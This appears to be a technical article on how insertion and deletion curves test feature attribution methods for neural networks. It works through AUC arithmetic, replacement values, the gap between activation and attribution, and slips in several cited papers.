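# Insertion and deletion curves for testing feature attribution, and what they miss when activation stands in for attribution

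## Features, activations and attribution scores

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input, or of the network's internal state, a score for how much it contributed. The output might be the label "fireboat" that a classifier gives an image, or the word "Paris" that a language model uses to complete a sentence. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and their results often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

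When two explanations of a model's output conflict, there is no known correct answer to check them against. For example, nobody knows which pixels in an image really produced the label "fireboat". Insertion and deletion curves are a standard way around this problem. The tester adds or removes parts in the order of their scores and records how the output changes.

A *feature* is any unit that gets a score, such as a pixel, a token (the word or word-piece that a language model reads), or something inside the network. The output to explain, F, is a single number, usually the raw score that the network computes for one class or one next token before turning scores into probabilities. The *attribution score* a_i is the importance that a method assigns to feature i for that F.

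### Checking without an answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that judging an attribution method by eye, such as by checking that the bright pixels lie on the boat in an image, confuses plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. They argue against using human judges to assess faithfulness because a person who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

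They also invent a system to show how much the two can differ. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users of this system do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

Comparing scores with human labels has the same flaw. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which some pixels of the leaf also get high scores. The network may well rely on the leaf, in which case those scores are correct, but a comparison with a box drawn around the butterfly would count them as errors.

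Faithfulness can be measured if it is defined more narrowly as how well attribution scores match what features do to the model's output when someone changes those features. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss tests of this kind under the name "erasure". They point out that such tests assume different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they decline to endorse. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that an image with altered pixels may look like nothing in the training data, and that the model's output score may drop for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could separate such artefacts from a misbehaving model or attribution method.

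### Features inside a model

Pixels and tokens are the obvious features, but we can also ask which parts of the internal state h at some layer produced the output. This state is a vector, often with a thousand or more entries, called neurons. Individual neurons are awkward units for attribution because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of h rather than to its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the topic.

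A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes in h and rebuilds it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n + e

The vector b is a constant bias. The *feature direction* d_i is a vector of length one, and the *activation* f_i is how strongly feature i is present on this input. In the common design, the SAE computes the activations by multiplying h by a learned matrix, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero. Each f_i is therefore zero or positive, and training pushes most of them to zero. The reconstruction error e is the part of h that the dictionary does not capture.

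A dictionary entry is an estimate, and the network may not contain a matching unit. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE can split one feature of the network into several entries. More worryingly, they cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

The dictionary usually has many more entries than h has dimensions, and this limits the geometry. A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so if n is larger than m, some of them must overlap. The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review, gives the least possible overlap. For n unit vectors, the largest cosine between any two (ignoring sign) is at least

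√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For m = 1,000 and n = 16,000, the bound is 0.031, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. The directions cannot all be exactly orthogonal, but the geometry forces only a slight departure. Random directions are also fairly close to orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.03, although the largest cosine among the 128 million pairs would be roughly 0.18. For any fixed tolerance, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with m. Directions whose pairwise cosines are close to zero are called *near-orthogonal*.

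Learned directions are not random, and in the toy models that Shi and colleagues describe, correlated data can produce clusters of directions that clearly overlap. Even small overlaps add up. The dot product of h with d_i gives f_i plus a small contribution from every other active feature. If 100 other features are active at strength 1 and their directions have cosines of about 0.03 with d_i, with random signs, the contamination is about 0.3. If all the signs agreed, it would be about 3. Near-orthogonality therefore helps mainly when few features are active at once.

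### From activation to attribution

An activation describes the state, and so far nothing connects it to F. The connection comes from asking what happens to F when h moves a small distance δ along d_i. To first order,

F(h + δ d_i) ≈ F(h) + δ (d_i · ∇F(h))

Here ∇F(h) is the gradient, the vector of rates at which F changes with each entry of h, and one backward pass through the network computes it. The dot product d_i · ∇F(h) is the *sensitivity* s_i: how fast F changes as h moves along the feature's direction. Removing feature i means taking its activation to zero, which is a step of δ = −f_i. Putting that step into the formula gives

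F(h) − F(h − f_i d_i) ≈ f_i s_i

The right-hand side is the attribution score called gradient times activation, a_i = f_i s_i. The value that a removed feature takes is its *replacement value*, which is zero here. With another replacement value r_i, such as the feature's average over a dataset, the same argument gives (f_i − r_i) s_i. For pixels, the directions are the coordinate axes, f_i is the pixel's value, and a_i becomes the older score, gradient times input.

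The attribution score a_i does not depend on the length of the direction vector d_i. Doubling d_i and halving the activation f_i leaves the sum for h unchanged and doubles the sensitivity, so a_i stays the same. Because the activation does depend on that length, comparing activations across features makes sense only when the lengths are fixed, as they are under the unit-length convention.

The formula is also used beyond SAEs. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) use transcoders to trace how image models recognise abstract concepts such as "angry". Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that approximate the output of one block of a layer from its input. To score the link from one feature to a later one, or to the output, they multiply the earlier feature's activation by the derivative of the later quantity with respect to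 that activation. This assumes that the features' contributions add up approximately linearly.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to explain why sensitivity is multiplied by activation. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, correctly indicate that the next dollar should go into the second. But multiplying each gradient by the amount invested shows that the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second, which is inconsistent with its own total.) Ranking the investments by size alone would also have put the first on top, without taking the returns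 into account.

The derivation assumes a small change, but removing a feature changes it by its full value, and the slope of F may change along the way. Ancona and colleagues note that the exact effect of removing an input feature is its value times the *average* gradient between zero and that value, while gradient times input uses only the gradient at that value. The difference can be large. For F(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, an example from Sarpong and Commey, gradient times input gives 0.034 because the curve has flattened out, but setting x to zero lowers F by 0.993. In real networks the difference varies. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient times input came closer to the effect of removal than the other gradient-based methods did on one small digit classifier, but on Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, every gradient-based method they tried often got the sign wrong.

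Single-feature removal, also called occlusion, avoids the approximation. It sets one feature to its replacement value, runs the network again and takes the fall in F as the score. This requires one run per feature, which is slow when there are thousands of them.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves all features together in a straight line from their replacement values to their actual values, averages the gradient along that line, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance it moved:

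a_i = (x_i − r_i) × (average of ∂F/∂x_i at r + α(x − r), for α from 0 to 1)

The scores add up exactly to the difference in F between the two ends of the line, a property called completeness.

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Let F be the product x_1 x_2, with both features equal to 1 and replacement values of zero. Removing either feature takes F from 1 to 0, so removal gives each a score of 1, as does gradient times input. Integrated gradients gives each a score of one half. Sarpong and Commey then change the replacement values to (1, 0), and integrated gradients assigns 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second feature now differs from its replacement value.

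Sundararajan and colleagues hoped to settle such choices with axioms because they had given up on empirical tests. The axioms have settled them only partly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying its axioms. They give four corrected versions, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method within a certain class that satisfies a given set of axioms. Someone who prefers other axioms can still prefer another method, and these proofs do not measure how accurately the scores describe a particular network.

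None of these methods can be perfectly faithful in general. Under the strict standard, the scores of any set of features must add up to the change in F from removing the whole set. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study, including all those above, meet this standard for sets of every size only if the model behaves linearly. A single score per feature cannot represent interactions between features. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

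### Being active and mattering to the output

Suppose a language model's input is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and F is the model's raw score for "Paris" as the next token. Here are four SAE features with invented numbers.

| Feature | Activation f_i | Sensitivity s_i | Attribution a_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is in English | 9 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| A place name comes next | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
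| Eiffel Tower | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Colosseum | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

Sorting by f_i gives the *activation order*: English, place name, Eiffel Tower. Sorting by a_i gives the *attribution order*, which here is the reverse for the three active features. The English feature has the highest activation but barely affects the score for "Paris". The Colosseum feature has a large sensitivity, and switching it on would lower that score, but it is inactive, so removing it changes nothing.

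The activations would also be the same for any other choice of F, because they depend only on the input, whereas attributions depend on F as well. If F were the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", the place-name feature would raise both scores by similar amounts, so its attribution would fall towards zero while its activation stayed at 4. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish features that can be decoded from the state from features that change behavior when someone intervenes on them. Evidence that a feature can be decoded is not evidence that intervening on it changes behavior.

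How often two features are active together is a separate statistic, computed over many inputs. Suppose a feature for capitalised names is active almost every time the Eiffel Tower feature is. Across a dataset, it will correlate with the answer "Paris", even if the output's sensitivity to it is zero and removing it never changes the output.

Co-activation is also easy to confuse with geometry, because people use words like "independent" for both. Feature directions are nearly orthogonal when their cosine similarity is close to zero, while activations are uncorrelated when they have no linear relation across inputs. Either property can hold without the other, even with only two features in a plane.

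Two features can have orthogonal directions and correlated activations, or overlapping directions and uncorrelated activations. Suppose the directions are d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0, 1), each feature is on for half of all inputs, and the two are both on or both off for nine inputs out of ten. The directions are orthogonal, but the activations have a correlation of 0.8. If d_2 is instead (0.8, 0.6) and two separate coin flips decide which features are on, the cosine between the directions is 0.8 and the correlation is zero.

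Training can link the correlation between two features' activations to the cosine between their directions. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which features that are rarely active together can share opposite directions with little interference, whereas features that are often active together may need separate directions. But the link depends on the data and the training objective, so the cosine alone isn't enough to infer the correlation.

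The difference also affects attribution. Suppose the gradient of F is (1, 0) in both cases. With orthogonal directions, the sensitivities are 1 and 0, so the second feature has no influence on F even though it is usually on when the first is. With overlapping directions, the sensitivities are 1 and 0.8, so the second feature has nearly as much influence as the first even though their activations are unrelated.

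## Computing insertion and deletion curves

A deletion curve starts from the intact input and tracks the output F while the tester removes features, most important first. An insertion curve starts from an input with every feature removed and tracks F while the tester restores them in the same order. If the attribution method has found the features that F depends on, F should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, giving a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

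The procedure for one input goes as follows.

1. Choose the output F and keep it fixed. For a classifier, F usually belongs to the class that the model predicts on the intact input, even if another class overtakes it along the way.
2. Compute the attribution scores once, on the intact input, and sort the features from highest to lowest, with a fixed rule for ties.
3. Choose the replacement value, such as black, the average color or a blurred copy of the pixel.
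4. Choose the step size, meaning how many features to change between one run of the model and the next.
5. For deletion, replace the next group of features in the order, run the model, record F, and repeat until no original features remain. For insertion, start with everything replaced and restore the groups in the same order.
6. Plot F against the share of features changed, from 0 to 1, join the points with straight lines and compute the area underneath (the trapezoid rule). This is the AUC.

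The tester repeats this for many inputs and averages the areas.

The choice of step size depends mostly on how much computation is practical. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so changing one at a time takes that many model runs per curve, while changing 500 at a time takes about a hundred. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, cite studies that stop early, changing only the top 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, on the grounds that a few pixels often decide the classification. The area under a partial curve depends only on the top of the ranking, so it isn't comparable with the area under a full curve.

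### From pixel flipping to RISE

The deletion test began as "pixel flipping". Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced an attribution method that passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the pixels. To check it on handwritten digits, they flipped pixels between black and white, highest attribution first, in steps of 1% of the image. The score for the correct digit dropped sharply. It dropped much more slowly when they began with the pixels whose attributions were closest to zero.

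Bach and colleagues flipped the highest-scoring pixels in an image of a 3, which turned it into an 8. Some of those pixels had been blank, which was evidence for a 3 because an 8 would have had ink there. They therefore chose not to judge their scores by how well they matched the digit's outline.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs and called the order "most relevant first". They replaced the first 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the image, with random values, one square at a time. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the test ten times to average out the randomness. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores. Their score was the area *over* the curve, the average drop in F since the start, so larger was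 better.

Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three collections. Surprisingly, ranking regions by gradient size did worse than a random order on one of them, a set of scene photographs called SUN397. This result would have been easy to miss if Samek and colleagues had not plotted every method relative to a random order.

The area *under* the deletion curve appeared a year later, in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) used it to compare versions of their method, with lower areas counting as better. They also drew the curves for highest-first, random and lowest-first removal together, using 5,000 small test images. As expected, the curve fell fastest for highest-first removal and slowest for lowest-first.

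*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the names "deletion" and "insertion" and the practice of reporting the areas under both curves. RISE is an attribution method that applies thousands of random masks to an image, records the class probability under each one, and scores each pixel by the average probability when that pixel is visible. To test it, Petsiuk and colleagues changed pixels in order from most to least important. For deletion, they set the pixels to a constant value. For insertion, they started with a heavily blurred image and restored the original pixels, because pasting real pixels onto a flat background can create misleading shapes, such as an oval patch that the classifier might classify as a balloon. They avoided blur for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

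These are their average scores on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for two classifiers.

| Test and classifier | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ResNet50 | 0.1076 | 0.1217 | 0.1232 | 0.1421 |
| Deletion, VGG16 | 0.0980 | 0.1014 | 0.1087 | 0.1158 |
| Insertion, ResNet50 | 0.7267 | 0.6940 | 0.6766 | 0.6618 |
| Insertion, VGG16 | 0.6663 | 0.6167 | 0.6149 | 0.5917 |

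RISE has the lowest deletion area and the highest insertion area on both networks. Insertion areas are better on ResNet50, but all four methods have lower, and so nominally better, deletion areas on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues say only that the values are better for ResNet50, which they find intuitive because it is the better classifier. Deletion areas are probably lower on VGG16 because a deletion curve starts at the model's probability for the intact image, so a less confident model's curve starts lower and has less area under it. Comparisons between methods are therefore safer when the model is the same. Petsiuk and colleagues also give no scores for a random order, so a reader can't compare RISE's 0.73 with a random baseline.

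### An additive example in full

The arithmetic is easiest to follow when F is additive, meaning each feature changes F by a fixed amount regardless of the others. Suppose five features have attributions of 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which equal their true effects on F, and F is 0 when all five are removed. The total T is then 10, and dividing F by T puts the curves on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Features changed | Insertion: F | Insertion: F/T | Deletion: F | Deletion: F/T |
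|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The trapezoid rule counts the two end points at half weight and the others at full weight, and each strip is one fifth of the axis wide:

Insertion AUC = (0/2 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.96 + 1/2) / 5 = 0.732

Deletion AUC = (1/2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.04 + 0/2) / 5 = 0.268

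Yoshikawa and Iwata instead take a plain average of the output after each step, leaving out the starting point, which would give 0.832 and 0.168 here. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, point out that end-point choices like this shift every ordering by the same amount, so they can't change which method scores best. The shift is 0.1 with five features and negligible with 50,000 pixels.

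A coarser step has a less uniform effect. Changing the five features two at a time, with one left over, gives an insertion AUC of 0.708 instead of 0.732. The coarser step also hides ranking mistakes within a group. Swapping the features worth 5 and 3 would not change the AUC, because the first step adds both.

Dividing by T becomes a problem when F is nearly the same for the intact input and the fully replaced one. This can happen with models that predict quantities such as house prices, which Hama and colleagues study. They use the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends. In the example, the area under that line is 0.5, so the insertion curve scores 0.232 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 2.32 in the units of F.

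### The area as a weighted sum

For additive outputs, a short formula replaces the drawing. Let n be the number of features and a_(j) the effect of the feature at rank j. In an insertion test with one feature per step, this feature arrives at the end of strip j. It raises the curve by a_(j)/T for the whole of the n − j strips that follow, and the straight line leading up to it adds half a strip more. Each strip has width 1/n. Adding up the features gives

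insertion AUC = (1/(nT)) × Σ_j (n − j + 1/2) a_(j)

Hama and colleagues derive the same result as an unnormalised sum. Applying the trapezoid correction and dividing by nT gives the version here. With the example's numbers, it equals (4.5 × 5 + 3.5 × 3 + 2.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 50 = 36.6/50 = 0.732.

The weights fall by exactly 1 from each rank to the next. If features with effects p and q sit at neighbouring ranks, with p first, swapping them moves p down one weight and q up one, and the AUC changes by

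−(p − q) / (nT)

Swapping the features with effects 5 and 3 lowers the insertion AUC by 2/50 = 0.04, while swapping those with effects 0.6 and 0.4 lowers it by only 0.004. Swapping any misordered pair of neighbours raises the AUC, so sorting from largest to smallest effect gives the highest possible value. Swapping features m ranks apart changes the AUC m times as much as swapping neighbours with the same difference in effect. Exchanging the first and last features in the example lowers the AUC by 4 × 4.6/50 = 0.368, to 0.364. Many small errors near the bottom of a ranking may therefore lower the AUC less than one large error at the top.

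The a_(j) in the formula are the real effects on F, and the method under test supplies only their order. A method that scored the five features 100, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would get 0.732, the same as the method with the correct values, even though it assigns the first feature 91% of the total when the true share is 50%. Testing the sizes of the scores requires a different measure, such as the strict standard of Ancona and colleagues, which compares sums of scores with changes in F.

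When some features have negative effects, the area under the insertion curve depends on whether features are sorted by signed or absolute value. Suppose four features are worth 9, 3, 2 and −4, so that T is again 10. Sorted by signed value, the insertion curve runs 0, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1, and its area is 1.0. Sorted by absolute value, the feature worth −4 moves up to second place, the curve dips to 0.5 after two steps, and the area is 0.675. This puts methods that report magnitudes without signs at a disadvantage. Because the curve can rise above 1 when F is a raw score and not a probability, the AUC can also exceed 1.

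A perfect ranking doesn't guarantee a high AUC. If all five features were worth 2, every order would score 0.5. If one feature were worth 10 and the others 0, the correct order would score 0.9. The area depends partly on how concentrated the effects are, which is a property of the model and the input rather than the attribution method.

### The score of a random order

In a random order, a feature is equally likely to land at any rank, so its average rank is (n + 1)/2 and its average weight in the formula is n/2. The expected insertion AUC is then (1/(nT)) × (n/2) × T = 0.5 for any additive output. With few features, the AUC varies a lot between shuffles (its standard deviation is about 0.12 in the five-feature example), so the comparison should average many shuffles.

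The figure of 0.5 depends on additivity. In the earlier example of a product of two features, each 1 when intact and 0 when removed, the insertion curve is 0, 0, 1 in either order because the output stays at 0 until both features are present. Its area is 0.25. Hama and colleagues give the general rule that an interaction among a set of features takes effect only when the last of them is inserted, and that in a random order the last of s features is inserted at rank s(n + 1)/(s + 1) on average. If the output needs s particular features together, a random order therefore scores about 1/(s + 1) when n is large, or about 0.1 for nine features.

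Recording a probability can have the same effect, even if the underlying score is additive. Suppose the model turns the five-feature score F into the probability 1/(1 + e^(7 − F)), which stays small until F approaches 7. The correct order now has an insertion AUC of 0.628 and a deletion AUC of 0.121, and the average over all orders is 0.340. Hama and colleagues show that the best insertion order is the same for any increasing function of an additive score, so the ranking of the features carries over, but the areas change. Someone who assumed chance was 0.5 would badly underrate the insertion AUC of 0.628.

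The tester therefore has to measure the random-order score for each model and setup. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) make the same point about the replacement value, which also changes the random-order curve.

### Two identities that papers mix up

In the five-feature example, the insertion and deletion areas add up to 1. When both tests go from most to least important, after k steps the insertion test has restored the top k features and the deletion test has removed the same k. Together the two inputs contain each feature exactly once, so if F is additive and both tests use the same replacement value, the two outputs sum to T at every step. We call this the *complement identity*. When it holds, the deletion curve is T minus the insertion curve, so reporting both adds no evidence.

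This does not hold when features interact. For the product of two features, the deletion curve runs 1, 0, 0 and has an area of 0.25. The insertion area is also 0.25, so the two sum to 0.5. If either feature alone were enough to give the full output, both areas would be 0.75 and the sum would be 1.5. In the probability example, the sum is 0.749. The RISE scores on ResNet50 sum to 0.834, but those two curves also used different replacement values.

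The *retracing identity* holds for any F. Inserting features from least to most important produces the same series of inputs as deleting them from most to least important, in reverse. With five features, for example, adding the two least important to an empty input gives the same input as deleting the three most important from the intact one. If both tests use the same replacement value, the model's outputs also match, so the two curves are mirror images and have equal areas. Hama and colleagues state this as a property of moving between two points in either direction. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) appears to rely on it too. It reports that, for methods with one score per feature, removal and generation tasks give identical areas and differ only in whether the tester maximises or minimises them.

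Four possible tests thus reduce to two.

| Test | AUC in the five-feature example | AUC for the product of two features |
|---|---|---|
| Insert, most important first | 0.732 | 0.25 |
| Delete, least important first | 0.732 | 0.25 |
| Delete, most important first | 0.268 | 0.25 |
| Insert, least important first | 0.268 | 0.25 |

The top two rows always match, as do the bottom two. A top row and a bottom row have to sum to 1 only for additive outputs.

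*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes the deletion curve as removing features from most to least relevant, but its formula removes the least relevant first, since the input after i steps still contains the top d − i of the d features. The formula also subtracts the output from 1. The paper concludes that the insertion AUC equals 1 minus the deletion AUC whenever both use the same replacement value. This is the retracing identity with one curve turned upside down, although it looks like the complement identity. It holds for any output under the paper's formula, apart from a small end-point term, but for the deletion test described in words it holds only if the output is additive.

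The difference matters because they infer that their reasoning about the best insertion order also covers deletion. In an example from Hama and colleagues, no single ranking is best for both. Three features add 3, 2 and 1 to F on their own, but the first two overlap, so together they add less than their sum, by an amount set here at 1.5. The best insertion order is first, third, second, with an AUC of 0.685, because the second feature adds little once the first is in place. In the usual deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked feature first, the best order is first, second, third, with an AUC of 0.463 against 0.537 for the best insertion order.

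The same example shows that an attribution method with strong theoretical support can produce a ranking that scores worse than another. The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect over all the orders in which the features could be added, and here the three values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Ranking by Shapley value gives first, second, third, which scores 0.648 at insertion, lower than the other order. Hama and colleagues don't regard this as an error in either measure. The AUC uses only the one context that the order creates, whereas the Shapley value averages over many.

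The January 2024 version of Blücher and colleagues' paper has a similar slip. A diagram correctly marks a low area as good when the most influential features are removed first and a high area as good when the least influential are removed first, but the formula swaps these labels. The formula runs the model on the leading features of the order, which amounts to inserting them, and inserting the most influential first gives the same area as removing the least influential first.

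Other papers have kept the usual order. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) defines both removal orders but always removes the most relevant features first, in a variant that retrains the model after each removal. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) still defines pixel flipping much as Binder and colleagues scored it in 2016.

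| Source | Order in which features change | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | Removal: highest score first, with near-zero and random orders for comparison | Fast fall |
| Samek and colleagues | Removal: most relevant first | Large area over the curve |
| Binder and colleagues | Removal: highest score first | Small area |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | Both tests: most important first | Small area for deletion, large for insertion |
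| Hama and colleagues | Insertion: largest increase in F first; deletion: largest decrease first | Large area between curve and straight line |
| *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* | Removal: most relevant first | Fast fall in accuracy |
| Yoshikawa and Iwata | Both tests: most important first | Small area for deletion, large for insertion |
| Blücher and colleagues | Removal: most influential first and least influential first | Small area for the former, large for the latter |
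| *Towards Symbolic XAI* | Both tests: most or least relevant first, depending on the task | Large or small area, to match |
| *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* | Removal: most relevant first | Small area |
| Møller and colleagues | Insertion: most relevant first; deletion: most relevant first in words, least relevant first in the formula | Large area for insertion, small for deletion |

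By the retracing identity, random insertion and random deletion have the same expected area for any output if they use the same replacement value, because the reverse of a random order is also random. Insertion AUC minus deletion AUC is then zero on average for a random order, even when neither area averages 0.5. In the five-feature example, the correct order scores 0.732 − 0.268 = 0.464. Blücher and colleagues recommend an equivalent quantity, the gap between the two removal curves, which they call the symmetric relevance gain. Møller and colleagues also subtract one area from the other in their experiments, but they follow RISE in using zero for deletion and blur for insertion, so the two sets of inputs no longer match and a random order need not average zero.

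## How replacement values and direct optimisation change the score

The choice of replacement value affects the height of a curve and can also change which ordering of the features is best, even when F is a simple weighted sum.

Suppose F = 2x_1 + 3x_2, with x_1 = 5 and x_2 = 3. Setting the first feature to zero lowers F by 10, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 9, so the first feature should rank higher. Now suppose the tester instead replaces each feature with its dataset average, which is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Replacing the first feature lowers F by 2 × (5 − 4) = 2, and replacing the second lowers it by 3 × (3 − 1) = 6, so the second should rank higher. Gradient times input scores the features 10 and 9 in both cases, so it gets the best possible AUC with zeros and the worst possible AUC with averages.

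Replacing features with zeros and replacing them with averages are both legitimate tests. The curve measures how much of F comes from each feature's whole value when the replacement is zero, and from the feature's difference from its usual value when the replacement is the average. An attribution method can score badly only because it assumes a different replacement value from the one used in the test. Some replacement values also fail to remove the feature. For example, painting pixels black can't remove a black dog, because its pixels are already close to black.

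### Rankings of attribution methods

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) study how the score depends on the replacement value, first in linear models and then in real networks. For a linear model with zero as the replacement value, they prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, single-feature removal and RISE all produce the best possible order. They then consider adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each "removed" feature. The noise averages 0.5, so it changes F by half the feature's weight on average, whatever the feature's original value, and the best order therefore depends only on the gradients.

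Picard and colleagues conclude that ranking features by gradient, highest first, is optimal in the noise test, but they apply an inequality in the wrong direction in the last step of their proof. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises F, so starting with the largest weights gives the highest deletion area instead of the lowest. The optimal order runs from the lowest gradient to the highest. Their broader point, that changing the replacement value changes which information the best ranking depends on, still holds.

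Picard and colleagues compared over 15 attribution methods using ResNet50 and more than 2,000 ImageNet images. They tried 11 replacement schemes, including random noise, a single fixed value, the local average, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image that keep only part of its frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods by deletion AUC changed greatly from one scheme to another. The ranking by insertion AUC was much steadier, but they argue that it was steady for a bad reason, discussed below.

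Blücher and colleagues hoped that the symmetric relevance gain, the gap between the two removal curves, would make rankings more consistent. Picard and colleagues computed it for 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement schemes and found that the rankings still shifted. They suspect the earlier results looked stable because Blücher and colleagues tested only schemes that remove little information.

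Changing the replacement value doesn't always change how methods rank. Møller and colleagues compared three methods on the image classifier ConvNeXt by insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, and the order was the same with noise, zeros and blur. Only the margins changed, with their own method leading RISE by 0.199 with zeros but by 0.063 with blur. This result doesn't conflict with the larger comparison of fifteen methods, because three methods with large gaps between them are less likely to swap places.

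### Two ways of removing text

A tester working with text can remove a token by dropping it, which shortens the input, or by putting another token in its place. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how much this choice matters for seven language models. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and removed the rest, either by dropping them, which they call "deletion", or by replacing them with tokens from other examples. They then measured how much of the original prediction remained, which amounts to measuring one point on an insertion curve.

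The phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" illustrates the difference. The model gives it a positive score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty text. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of the increase over the empty text. If random tokens fill the gaps instead, the score is 0.61, which preserves 39%.

Basu and Chakraborty also compare each explanation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is roughly chance. The win rates for dropping and replacing tokens differed most for Llama 3.2 on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Ranking tokens by attention, the weights with which the model combines information from different tokens, had a win rate of 86.4% with dropping and 42.6% with replacement. Ranking by gradients had win rates of 83.7% and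 83.4%, so attention was slightly ahead of gradients when tokens were dropped but far behind when they were replaced.

On short texts, Basu and Chakraborty report a median gap of 1.7 points between win rates with dropping and with replacement. On one task, Qwen's two win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Still, in 5 of the 28 comparisons for attention, switching methods moved the win rate across 55%, their minimum for positive evidence. The gap usually reversed on long film reviews, where Llama 3.2 scored 71.3% with dropping and 91.8% with replacement. They suggest that dropping most of a long review leaves badly damaged text.

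Comparing explanations with random sets also revealed failures that are not visible in a raw score. In 18 of the 56 English settings with dropped tokens, the explanation had a win rate below 50%. Gradients account for 14 of these, often because they gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Three of the 18 win rates are above 48%, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but the lowest is 29.5%, so picking tokens at random would have worked better in that setting.

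### When the edited input is strange

Sundararajan and colleagues warned that F can fall simply because an edited image is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data. The curve alone cannot show whether F fell for this reason or because the edit removed something the model was using.

In a second experiment, Basu and Chakraborty compared their test with ERASER, an older benchmark that measures how far removing the highlighted text lowers the output, without comparing the drop with that from random removals. They applied both tests to step-by-step reasoning from ten large models, treating each step as a feature. The tests disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of these the explanation passed ERASER but failed the comparison with random removals. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a sentiment task, ERASER's score was 0.86 out of 1, yet removing the highlighted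 steps did more damage than random removals only 20% of the time.

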